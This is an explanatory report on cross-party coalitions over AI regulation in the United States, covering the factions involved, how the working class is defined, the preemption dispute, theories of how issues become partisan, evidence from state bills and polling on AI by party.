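# Coalitions between AI safety advocates, working-class voters and conservatives in the United States

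## The groups involved and the events that brought them together

Both major parties in the United States are divided over whether the government should restrain AI companies, and since 2025 some supporters of restraint on each side have begun to act together. They include AI safety advocates, the people and organisations whose main concern is severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems. These advocates are few, mostly highly educated, and mostly outside the Republican Party and the unions. Some now seek allies among conservatives, religious groups, organised labour and working-class voters, hoping to form a cross-party coalition whose members work together on AI while still disagreeing about nearly everything else.

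### The parties and what they want

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) identifies six camps: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Kate Gage writes from the left. She is executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, which helps progressive organisations adopt new technology. Higher Ground Labs announced the institute after the 2024 election, hoping it would strengthen Democratic groups. According to an online biography, Gage also spent eight years in the Obama administration and co-founded an organisation that places technologists in local progressive groups. Someone on the right might well divide the field differently. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, describes three camps among conservatives alone: sceptics, techno-optimists, and a large and persuadable middle.

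Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the AI Safety faction to the Extropians, a mailing list of technology enthusiasts, around 1995. The teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky became a prominent voice on the list and later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI safety advocates today want binding rules for the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, but they disagree about how far the rules should go. Gage's *The AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the guide, contrasts Yudkowsky's institute, which wants to shut development down, with the funder Coefficient Giving and the AI company Anthropic, which builds frontier models itself. Much of the money for AI safety work comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members first focused on global poverty and now worry a good deal about existential risk. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety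 debate is confusing* (2026) treats effective altruists as a separate camp because they mostly fund the work, while "safetyists" do the research and campaigning.

The researchers and campaigners whom journalists usually group under "AI ethics" want policy to address the harm AI already does. They point to biased hiring and face-recognition systems, mass surveillance, the exploitation of workers and environmental damage from data centres. Some regard talk of human extinction as a distraction. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe an apparent conflict between this group and AI safety advocates that had existed for years before open letters and press attention made it more visible. People in the group often focus on corporate power. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, for example, argues that nobody can hold the industry accountable without confronting the power of firms such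 as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta.

Many progressives share that view of the companies. They want to tax AI wealth, slow the building of data centres and bring the technology under democratic control. Saunders, in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, lists some proposals: Senator Elizabeth Warren's excise tax on the electricity that data centres consume, Representative Greg Casar's tax on AI itself, and a statewide moratorium on new data centres that New York's legislature passed. Gage assigns this politics to the AI Populists, a faction she defines by the question "who has power?", while the other factions start from what AI is. Progressives disagree about the technology, though. Jackson (2026), in *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI*, found that some see it as a source of prosperity that needs good governance, while others think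 it is inherently extractive. Extinction risk is also part of the argument, though its place there is contested. *The AI Emergency Is Already Here*, an opinion essay in Common Dreams, includes it among the reasons for democratic control of AI and criticises many progressives for still treating AI as a secondary issue.

The MAGA populists are Trump-aligned conservatives who distrust large technology companies. The best known are Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. They complain about lost jobs, the industry's political power and the safety of children. Bannon wants to slow AI development, create a national regulator and cut China off completely from American AI technology, according to Texas Public Radio.

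Religious conservatives overlap with the populists, but they start from family, faith and community. They favour measures such as limits on minors' access to chatbots. Many draw on Christian social thought, including *Magnifica humanitas*, a papal encyclical on the dangers of AI. The American Conservative reports that conservative sceptics received the encyclical warmly. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, says in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) that Trump should listen to the pro-family movement, religious Americans and workers if he wants an AI policy that his own voters will embrace.

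The tech right consists of technology investors and executives allied with Republicans who oppose most AI regulation. It wants fast development, few rules and a single federal framework, and it argues that restraint could give China the lead. Its leading figures include David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Andreessen and Horowitz helped to found Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the tech right and the nationalist populists also disagree over immigration and foreign policy, so AI did not create their quarrel. Most elected Republicans belong to neither side. The American Conservative describes them as generally pro-business, knowing little about AI policy and leaning towards the techno-optimists,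 while making minor concessions on matters such as data centres' electricity bills. A coalition that wants Republican votes in Congress has to win them largely from these unaligned Republicans.

Organised labour wants protection against job losses and a say in how employers use AI, but its unions have different interests. Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) reported that the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, brought labour leaders and members of Congress together in Washington in March 2026 to plan a response to job losses from AI. The building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring. Actors' and writers' unions are fighting over consent and payment for training data, and the American Federation of Teachers helps fund a super PAC that campaigns against AI-industry money. Gage observes that the AFL-CIO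 has not united these unions behind a single position.

Gage's scheme has no separate faction for labour or religious conservatives, two of the groups that AI safety advocates most want to reach. Her sixth faction, the Pragmatists, shapes the text of bills and stays out of campaigns. Some organisations also fit the scheme badly. She describes the Alliance for a Better Future as a pro-AI group allied with the Tech Right, while The American Conservative calls it socially conservative and quotes one of its advisers, Brad Littlejohn, comparing AI development to a runaway train. The scheme is most useful as a guide to which groups disagree with each other. Gage also warns that they understand "safety" differently. AI safety advocates use it to mean preventing extinction, the ethics camp preventing discrimination, and MAGA populists protecting children. The Tech Right sees the word as a pretext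 for regulation that favours established firms. Groups can therefore sign a common call for "safe AI" while wanting quite different laws.

### Who counts as working class

A coalition with the working class is similarly hard to describe, because researchers measure class in several ways that identify different groups of people. In the surveys and election studies that bear on AI, a working-class voter may be someone without a four-year degree, with a low household income, or in a manual or service job.

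Education is the usual way to define the working class, largely for convenience. The political analyst Ruy Teixeira told Marketplace (2016) that occupation is "too expensive and hard to ask" and that any income line is arbitrary and shifts with inflation, which leaves the split between people with and without degrees. Demos' *Defining the Working Class* gives better reasons for using education, which is closely related to job quality and is recorded consistently in both economic and political datasets. Voters without degrees, the working class by this measure, make up about 60 percent of the electorate, according to The Hill.

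A group that size includes many people who are not poor and do no manual work. The political scientists Carnes and Lupu note in *The White Working Class and the 2016 Election* that white Americans without degrees range from low-paid labourers to business leaders. In an article that Portside reposted, they report that nearly 60 percent of white Trump voters without degrees in 2016 were in the top half of the income distribution, and that one in five had a household income above $100,000.

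Income has the opposite fault as a measure of class. It includes people few would call working class. Carnes and Lupu give the example of a Princeton doctoral student who earns about as much as a factory worker. It can also leave out electricians and plumbers, who may earn a great deal, as Fiorina points out. Incomes rise and fall with hours and jobs, so a household classified by income can change class within a year. Living costs also vary by place, so $45,000 buys less in New York than in Omaha.

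Many scholars prefer to define the working class by occupation, since it records how a person earns a living, but this still requires deciding which jobs count. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *2026 CORE Working Class Candidates FAQs* (2026) leaves out police officers, farm owners and people who own small businesses in working-class trades. Carnes and Lupu also preferred occupation, but most of their surveys lacked the data, so they counted people as working class if they had no college degree and a household income below the national median, which was nearly $60,000 in 2016. Where they could compare this measure with an occupational one, the two gave the same result for more than 80 percent of respondents. That is close enough for broad conclusions about an electorate, but the classification of a sizeable minority still depends on the method.

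Pollsters can also ask people whether they see themselves as working class. In a Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 adults from January 2026, 60 percent said the term described them extremely or very well (Shepard, Hartig and colleagues, 2026, *Who Sees Themselves as Working Class?*). The table gives that percentage for several groups, and each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

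| Group | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 60 | 67 | 55 |
| No four-year degree | 66 | 72 | 61 |
| Four-year degree | 50 | 56 | 44 |
| Lower income | 57 | 62 | 52 |
| Upper income | 50 | 61 | 38 |
| Blue-collar workers | 77 | 82 | 72 |

Half of all graduates call themselves working class, and upper-income Republicans do so about as often as lower-income ones. The gap between the parties in how often people describe themselves this way remained when Shepard and colleagues accounted for income, education, occupation and other factors. Self-description therefore partly measures political identity, which makes it hard to use to separate the effects of class and party on opinions about AI. Carnes and Lupu add that people may change their answer when the news keeps describing voters like them as working class.

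How a study measures class affects what its findings mean for a coalition. If it finds that people without degrees distrust AI, that result covers a majority of voters, many of whom are financially comfortable. Findings about warehouse workers or low-income households cover fewer people, who have more at risk if they lose a job.

### Preemption and the need for votes

These groups have come into contact most through a dispute over preemption, a federal measure that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law, so Congress can preempt the states by passing a statute. The statute can replace state rules with a national standard, or it can block them without replacing them, which is called a moratorium.

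A president cannot achieve the same thing by decree. The executive order that Trump signed in December 2025 instead pressures states by instructing his administration to sue those that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach*). A state's law stands until a court strikes it down or the legislature gives in, but the threat alone may deter other states from legislating.

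Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country and fear that state laws will slow American companies in a race with China. People who want almost any kind of AI rules have spent years working for them in state capitals, and preemption threatens that work. A child-safety campaigner, a union and an AI safety advocate may want three different state laws, and a broad federal ban would block all three. Some conservatives also object on constitutional grounds. Weigel reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, argued that states must keep the right to legislate on AI as on anything else.

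Passing a federal law is harder than blocking one, because a bill normally needs a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Either party rarely holds 60 Senate seats, so rules for frontier models need support from both parties unless one of them wins very large majorities. AI safety advocates can offer technical knowledge and, through sympathetic donors in the industry, substantial money, but not many votes. Money has not reliably made up for that. In a Democratic congressional primary in New York in 2026, super PACs on the safety side outspent the industry side by 2.6 to 1, by Gage's figures, and their candidate still lost. The race is weak evidence about AI as an issue, because it had eight candidates and one rival had separate backing from the billionaire Michael Bloomberg, but it shows that a large budget was not enough to win even a favourable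 district.

Unions, churches and populist movements have members, local organisations and leaders whom voters already trust, all of which AI safety advocates lack. They also reach legislators who would ignore a researcher from San Francisco. It is harder to establish whether a particular ally can persuade its supporters to join a coalition. Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns on AI, presents itself as the voice of the MAGA base, but *AI scrambles the political map* (Axios, 2026) cites a source familiar with the administration who said that nobody in the group has any access or influence in the White House.

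### Chronology

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, publishes an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **December 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
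- **March 2026:** Conservative, progressive, labour and religious groups issue *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).
- **May 2026:** Conservatives publish a letter calling for rules on AI.
- **September 2026:** Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both speak at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.
- **November 2026:** AI-focused super PACs face their first general election, in midterms in which Democrats flip more than 40 House seats.

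## Theories of how new issues become partisan, and a test in state legislatures

An alliance between AI safety advocates, unions and conservatives is easier to build while neither party has a settled position on AI. Once the parties have taken sides, a legislator who wants to join has to break with colleagues. Political scientists and economists studied how alliances form around a policy, and how a party comes to claim a policy as its own, long before AI became a political issue. The best evidence on how their ideas apply to AI comes from state legislatures between 2019 and 2022.

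### Beliefs, reputations and interests

The political scientist Paul Sabatier proposed the advocacy coalition framework in 1988, in *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change*, to explain how policy changes over a decade or more. He and Christopher Weible revised it in *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007). The framework starts with the policy subsystem, meaning everyone who regularly tries to influence policy on one subject in one place, such as water in California. This includes legislators, officials and lobbyists, as well as researchers and journalists who specialise in the subject. People in a subsystem form an advocacy coalition when they share similar basic beliefs about the subject and coordinate at least some of what they do. A subsystem usually contains two to five coalitions.

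Sabatier sorts beliefs by how hard they are to change. Deep core beliefs concern liberty, equality and the proper role of government, and people mostly acquire them in childhood. Policy core beliefs apply those values to a whole subject, such as whether government or the market should deal with water pollution. These beliefs hold a coalition together and rarely change. Secondary beliefs cover details, such as a budget or a rule for one locality, and new evidence can shift them. People who disagree about the policy core can still agree on a detail. Sabatier notes that around Lake Tahoe, supporters of development and supporters of preservation might both accept limits on building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe.

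Cross-party agreement on AI could be of either kind. If MAGA populists and AI safety advocates both believe that government must control what AI companies build, they share a policy core belief and could work together for years. If they only like the same chatbot bill, their agreement is closer to the one at Lake Tahoe and may not last to the next bill.

Fear also keeps coalitions together in old disputes. People remember defeats better than victories and come to see their opponents as more powerful and malicious than they are, which Sabatier calls the devil shift. A new issue has no such history. Many participants have not decided what they want, and few organisations have staff who specialise in the subject. Coalitions are therefore loose, and unusual partners can easily join or leave them.

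Critics have asked why people with similar beliefs would bother to work together. Sabatier answers that allies who trust each other can coordinate with little effort, for example by watching what the others do and adapting their own plans, but he concedes that nobody had yet tested this explanation. The evidence on motives is mixed. In one study he cites, shared beliefs predicted who worked together better than perceived power did, while in another, participants gave up some core beliefs for party unity and votes. Such trades particularly endanger a cross-party coalition, because its members in Congress answer to rival leaders.

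Party reputations add to the pressure on new issues to become partisan. Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, argued that voters consider each party more competent on certain problems, and that candidates therefore emphasise the problems on which their party has the advantage. He compared news reports, voters' accounts of the most important problems, and votes in presidential elections from 1960 to 1992. Candidates did emphasise different problems, and voters' concerns influenced their votes beyond what the standard predictors explained. Petrocik et al. (2003), in *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000*, argued that neither party permanently owns the state of the economy or national security, because either can gain the advantage when events let it claim credit or assign blame.

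Neither party clearly owned AI as an issue in 2026. In an NBC News survey of registered voters that ended in early March, 20 percent thought Republicans were better at handling AI, 19 percent thought Democrats were, and 33 percent said neither was doing a good job (Newsmax, *Poll*, 2026). Fox News (2026) had Democrats ahead by 51 to 46 in April, within the margin of error. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic lead. These inconsistent results suggest that many voters have no firm view. If one party came to own AI, its candidates would gain by campaigning on it and their opponents would do better to change the subject. A cross-party coalition would then be short of partners in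 the other party.

Allies can also want the same law for different reasons. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, named this pattern after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had been surprised in an earlier government job to find that some companies feared losing costly regulations.

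*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle 1999) argues that lasting social regulation needs both "Baptists", who supply a moral case that politicians can repeat in public, and "bootleggers", who supply money. The two groups may agree only on the details of one rule. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, which would cost them customers. Yandle's favorite example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, including plants that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. Groups tied to high-sulfur coal in the eastern states also celebrated, because the rule removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal.

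The tech right makes a version of this charge when it calls AI safety a pretext for rules that favour established firms. Yandle's account makes such charges easy, because almost every law benefits somebody whom a determined critic can call a bootlegger. The account is more useful as practical advice to find out who gains from each clause of a bill. The moral argument needs equal care. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later review of the theory, concludes that the kind of "Baptist" argument that wins can vary dramatically between administrations.

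### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, used the literature on policymaking to study why early AI bills often won votes from both parties. They identify four features of a proposal that can set off party loyalties or leave them alone:

- Problem definition. A sponsor can describe a hiring algorithm as a secret process that applicants cannot inspect, or as a source of racial discrimination. The description in terms of race brings in a dispute on which the parties already have positions.
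- Policy tool. A duty to inform people costs little. A licence, a ban or a new agency raises the question of how large government should be.
- Stakeholders. Legislators take cues from who testifies. Civil rights groups facing business associations look like a familiar party contest, whereas academics can be credible to both sides.
- Placement in an existing policy area. A bill on police software can inherit the politics of criminal justice, along with its committees, lobbyists and grudges.

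AI fits into many policy areas, so advocates have some choice about where to place it. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for defining the problem, picking the tool and recruiting witnesses so that a bill is debated in the policy area where it will meet the least resistance. This resembles the older political science idea of venue shopping, in which advocates choose the institution most likely to favour them, but subsystem shopping can change the subject of the debate without changing the legislature.

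### What state legislators thought

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators. Offices in 44 states returned 129 responses, a rate of about 2 percent, and none came from California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to general questions about AI. Sixty-five percent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant difference by party, and 96 percent wanted AI to be carefully managed. Asked to choose between two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said that social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than something easy to address. Fewer respondents, 45 percent, supported making companies assess the risks of certain AI products, but this support did not differ significantly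 by party either.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how far government should go. Formal regulation was favored by 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans, while most Republicans preferred that government monitor AI and offer incentives. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building government's own expertise in AI. The shares who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits also varied with how it was used.

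| Use of AI | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 |
| Policing | 51 | 18 |
| Automating labour | 30 | 18 |
| Personalised recommendations | 53 | 48 |
| Self-driving cars | 28 | 31 |

Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so chance alone could move any Democratic percentage by as much as 15 points. The gaps on weapons and policing are too large to dismiss as chance, but the gap on labour could be. A survey this small can also easily miss a moderate difference between the parties, so the findings of agreement call for caution too. Legislators who answer an email about AI may also be unusually interested in it.

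When legislators ranked groups by how much their advice mattered, Republicans ranked private companies far higher than Democrats did. But on ethical and social questions, both parties on average ranked academics second among seven groups.

### Bills in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

Jacobson and colleagues then examined committee hearings, floor debates and votes on five bills that became law. Most of the 19 AI measures they found from these years promoted AI, set up a study or built up government capacity. The five bills imposed rules, so they were a harder test of cooperation.

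| Bill | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 118 (2019) | Open pretrial risk assessment tools to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois HB 2557 (2019) | Tell job applicants when AI reviews their video interviews, and get consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois HB 53 (2021) | Report applicants' race where AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | A small group of Republicans opposed |
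| Colorado SB 169 (2021) | Make insurers test their algorithms for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado S 113 (2022) | Pause new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Republicans divided |

Idaho's bill concerned software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, at first wanted to require proof that the tools were free of racial bias. Opponents disputed that the bias existed, and a lawyer for the state's criminal defence association called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". Chaney and his allies turned to transparency, arguing that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. After a narrow committee vote, they dropped the requirement to prove the tools were unbiased, and the bill passed unanimously.

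A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union also told legislators about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for low-income people. The example interested some who had opposed the bill, because it shifted the subject from criminal justice to the state's use of AI. Idaho also had bootleggers in the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers that played a central part in drafting and amending the bill. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the risk tools could encourage. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that an industry threatened by AI can win Republicans over to regulation, while an industry that uses AI might turn them against it.

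Illinois's 2019 law required little of employers, and the Chamber of Commerce registered its support. Two years later the debate moved from privacy to racial bias, and an amendment required employers to report data. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the amendment as "dipping our toe in the water", but some of his colleagues saw it as a burden on small businesses.

The contrast between the Colorado bills is the most instructive. The insurance law lost every Republican, although it only required companies to test themselves and report, without enforcement. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce testified against it or sought radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour. No academics testified. The facial recognition law was tougher but attracted Republicans, including some who had vocally opposed the insurance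 bill. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. The police chiefs' association also wanted a pause. The sponsors covered schools as well as the police, which helped keep the debate from being only about crime.

A mild policy tool is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for Republican votes. It is harder to say which trigger decided the outcome in Colorado, because the two bills differed in the problem they addressed, the witnesses, the policy area and whether they regulated government or business. There are too few cases to separate these influences.

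Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". A Republican could accept a notice requirement because it endorsed the use of AI and might prevent stricter rules, while a Democrat could accept it as a first step towards them. Their disagreement surfaces when someone proposes a stricter rule, as happened in Illinois. The Senate's near-unanimous vote against the moratorium on state AI laws may also have hidden disagreement, since senators did not have to agree on any particular rule.

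The researchers give further reasons cooperation became harder. Advocates tied AI more closely to subjects already associated with one party or the other, and AI developers learned to coordinate their lobbying. The researchers also expect concrete risks to replace the vague "unknown risks" on which legislators had deferred to academics. The evidence that cooperation declined is thinner than the evidence for the early agreement. The survey and cases end in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT had much effect on politics, so for later years the researchers rely on other people's polling and on federal events such as the renaming of the AI Safety Institute. They also chose only bills that passed, so they could not observe any that party conflict had blocked.

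### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) covers the period when the state study ends. It reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations about most of AI's effects. They differed more on policy, with Democrats giving stronger support to a broad range of measures, including rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair.

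The partisan gap in support for government regulation of AI in general nevertheless shrank from 32 points to 16, as support rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. This does not fit well with steadily growing polarisation. One explanation is that more Republicans came to support regulation in general while the parties still disagreed about particular rules, much as they had in the state survey. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) also reported that, in the wider public, members of both parties were equally concerned about AI but differed in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it effectively.

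Shared worry gives advocates a hearing in both parties, but they still have to agree on a remedy. Officials' views may also spread to voters in their party, since Hatz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people follow their own party's politicians on polarised issues. Experiments on party cues can test this claim more directly.

### One testing rule in four policy areas

None of the five state bills would have required developers to test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release and give the results to a public agency, so any forecast of how legislators would respond to such a bill is an inference from weaker evidence. The proposal looks promising if it only requires testing and disclosure, since legislators of both parties gave similar support to risk assessments. A power to block a model's release would be formal regulation of the sort that most Republicans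 in the survey rejected, and Republicans would also resist a large new agency to run the tests.

If presented as a national security measure, the rule would address models that help someone attack a power grid or build a weapon. This framing suits Republicans, who care more than Democrats about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an account of an AP-NORC poll. It also gives opponents their best argument, that testing slows American companies down. That argument seems to be less persuasive to voters than the industry might hope. In Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence*, eight in ten preferred developing AI carefully to advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026)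 found that more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead to China. Democrats might object if the rule put the military in charge, because they distrust AI weapons.

A focus on child safety would attract religious conservatives and parents, and would avoid the quarrel over China. Both parties might accept it, since their state legislators have similar worries about personalised recommendations, such as those on social media. But a sponsor who promises to protect children will want to test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, and a model can pass that test while giving expert help with a biological weapon. A bill could therefore pass without the provision that AI safety advocates cared about.

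The labour frame has wide public support. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll, including most Republicans and most Democrats, called protecting the workforce highly important. It would probably do worse in a legislature, because it would make the bill a dispute between unions and employers, many of whom use AI and would resist new duties. The frame also fits the bill poorly, because a test for dangerous capabilities does not protect anyone's job. Unions would reasonably ask for tests of how many workers a model could replace, or for a say in how employers use it.

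Consumer protection is the most logical fit for the rule, since governments already require safety tests for many products. But it is also the riskiest choice politically, because it invites the conflict between business and consumer groups that produced a party-line vote on insurance in Colorado. A sponsor could reduce the risk by recruiting companies that buy AI models and do not want to inherit their faults. If those companies testified in favour, Republicans would hear from businesses on both sides.

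National security with a disclosure requirement therefore looks like the best of the four for winning Republican votes without changing what the test measures. Sponsors could also present the rule as a way to keep AI under human control, which about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll, including most of both parties, called highly important. Jacobson and colleagues found cooperation more likely when advocates described AI as a new problem rather than a worse version of an old one, and loss of control is a very new problem. The disadvantage of this framing is that no established industry or constituency yet has an obvious reason to lobby for it.

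## Opinion surveys by party

Polls about AI measure four opinions that news reports often confuse: what people think of AI itself, what they think of the companies that make it, whether they want rules, and whether they trust the government to make them. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that "trust in artificial intelligence has a partisan gap", but the poll it described ranks companies by reputation. A voter can dislike AI but admire Nvidia, or want strict rules but not trust the government to make them.

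The survey question that matters most to a coalition that wants to pass a law is whether people support regulation. Majorities in both parties want more of it, and the gap between the parties is wide but did not grow in the first half of 2026. On the other three questions, the parties have reversed their relative positions or moved further apart since 2023 or 2024.

### Sampling error in party figures

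Many of these polls have samples of about 1,000 people, and the published margin of error applies to the whole sample. Results for each party are less precise because they are based on fewer people.

Suppose a poll of 1,000 people includes 400 Republicans and 400 Democrats, and about half of each group supports a rule. The standard error of each party's figure, which measures how much it would vary from one random sample to the next, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400, or 2.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent margin of error, about 4.9 points. The gap between the parties has a larger margin because chance affects both figures: the square root of 4.9² + 4.9², or about 7 points. If 57 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans support the rule, the 5-point gap is within that margin, and the parties may not differ at all. The gap would have to widen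 by about 10 points between two polls of this size for the change to exceed its own margin of error.

Weighting usually widens a poll's margin of error, because counting some respondents more heavily to make the sample match the population adds variation. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In the later one, weighting raised the margin for all 1,320 respondents from 2.7 points to 3.5. With the same adjustment, the margin for the gap between its 515 Republicans and 643 Democrats is about 7.5 points. These margins don't account for leading questions or for people who refuse to take part.

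### Views of AI itself

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026), gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

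| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Republicans minus Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | +14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | +13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | +9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | −1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | −7 |

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) notes that the 2021 question was longer and explained what AI programs do. The party figures were identical a year later with the shorter question, so the change in wording probably made little difference.

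The near-tie came from a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025, which Pew Research Center published that November. It was the first time the parties had been equally concerned. A year later, in a survey of 3,488 adults, Democrats were more worried than Republicans by 7 points. If each party made up about 45 percent of that sample, the gap has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so it is probably real. The widening over that year is less certain, because the 6-point change barely exceeds its margin of error of about 5 points. The parties have certainly reversed positions since 2023, with a 20-point shift that came half from falling concern among Republicans and half from rising concern among Democrats.

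Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it hardly changed among moderates in both parties. This decline among conservatives is awkward for MAGA populists such as Bannon, who campaign against the industry in the name of conservative voters. Fox News polling also found concern rising on the left. The share of Democrats who were very or extremely worried about AI rose by 10 points in two years, and the share of liberals by 13.

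Other polls in 2026 also found Democrats more negative about AI than Republicans, though the size of the gap varied. NBC News interviewed 1,000 registered voters from February 27 to March 3 and asked how they felt about AI and a list of politicians and institutions. Twenty-six percent viewed AI favourably and 46 percent unfavourably, and only Iran had a lower favourable score, according to The Washington Times. Republicans split evenly, with 33 percent on each side, while Democrats were negative by 56 to 20, The Greek Courier (2026) reported. Net favourability was zero among Republicans, −22 among independents and −36 among Democrats.

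In October an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked whether AI was good or bad for society. Sixty-three percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans said bad, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times published the same month, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The Annenberg survey of June and July asked about AI's effect on the country over ten years. Forty-one percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected it to be negative, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

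In the Annenberg survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. But Republicans and Democrats used AI about equally often, so experience with AI does not explain the party gap.

In the ABC poll, majorities of both parties saw a high risk that AI would break into secure computer systems or eliminate many jobs. The parties differed much more on inequality, which 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans called a high risk. Only minorities, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans, saw a high risk of human extinction, the danger that most concerns AI safety advocates. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The two results are compatible because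 concern is a milder opinion, and people can be concerned about a risk without rating it as high.

### Views of AI companies

In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the share had fallen to 53 percent among Republicans and risen to 65 percent among Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults. That still leaves the MAGA populists a large audience among Republicans.

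The Axios Harris Poll 100, published in May 2026, ranks the most visible companies in America by reputation. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The scores are reputation ratings, not percentages of respondents. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. John Gerzema, who heads the pollster Harris, said that Big Tech had leaned left in the poll for a decade and that the AI firms other than Anthropic had now shifted right.

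Anthropic ranked 15th overall and OpenAI ranked 68th, and the parties' scores for Anthropic differed by one point. Anthropic is close to the AI safety camp, so a good reputation in both parties could help that camp's case. But few people know the company from its products. In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center found that 6 percent of adults used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, compared with 44 percent who used ChatGPT. Anthropic's reputation could therefore change quickly if one party's leaders attack or praise the company.

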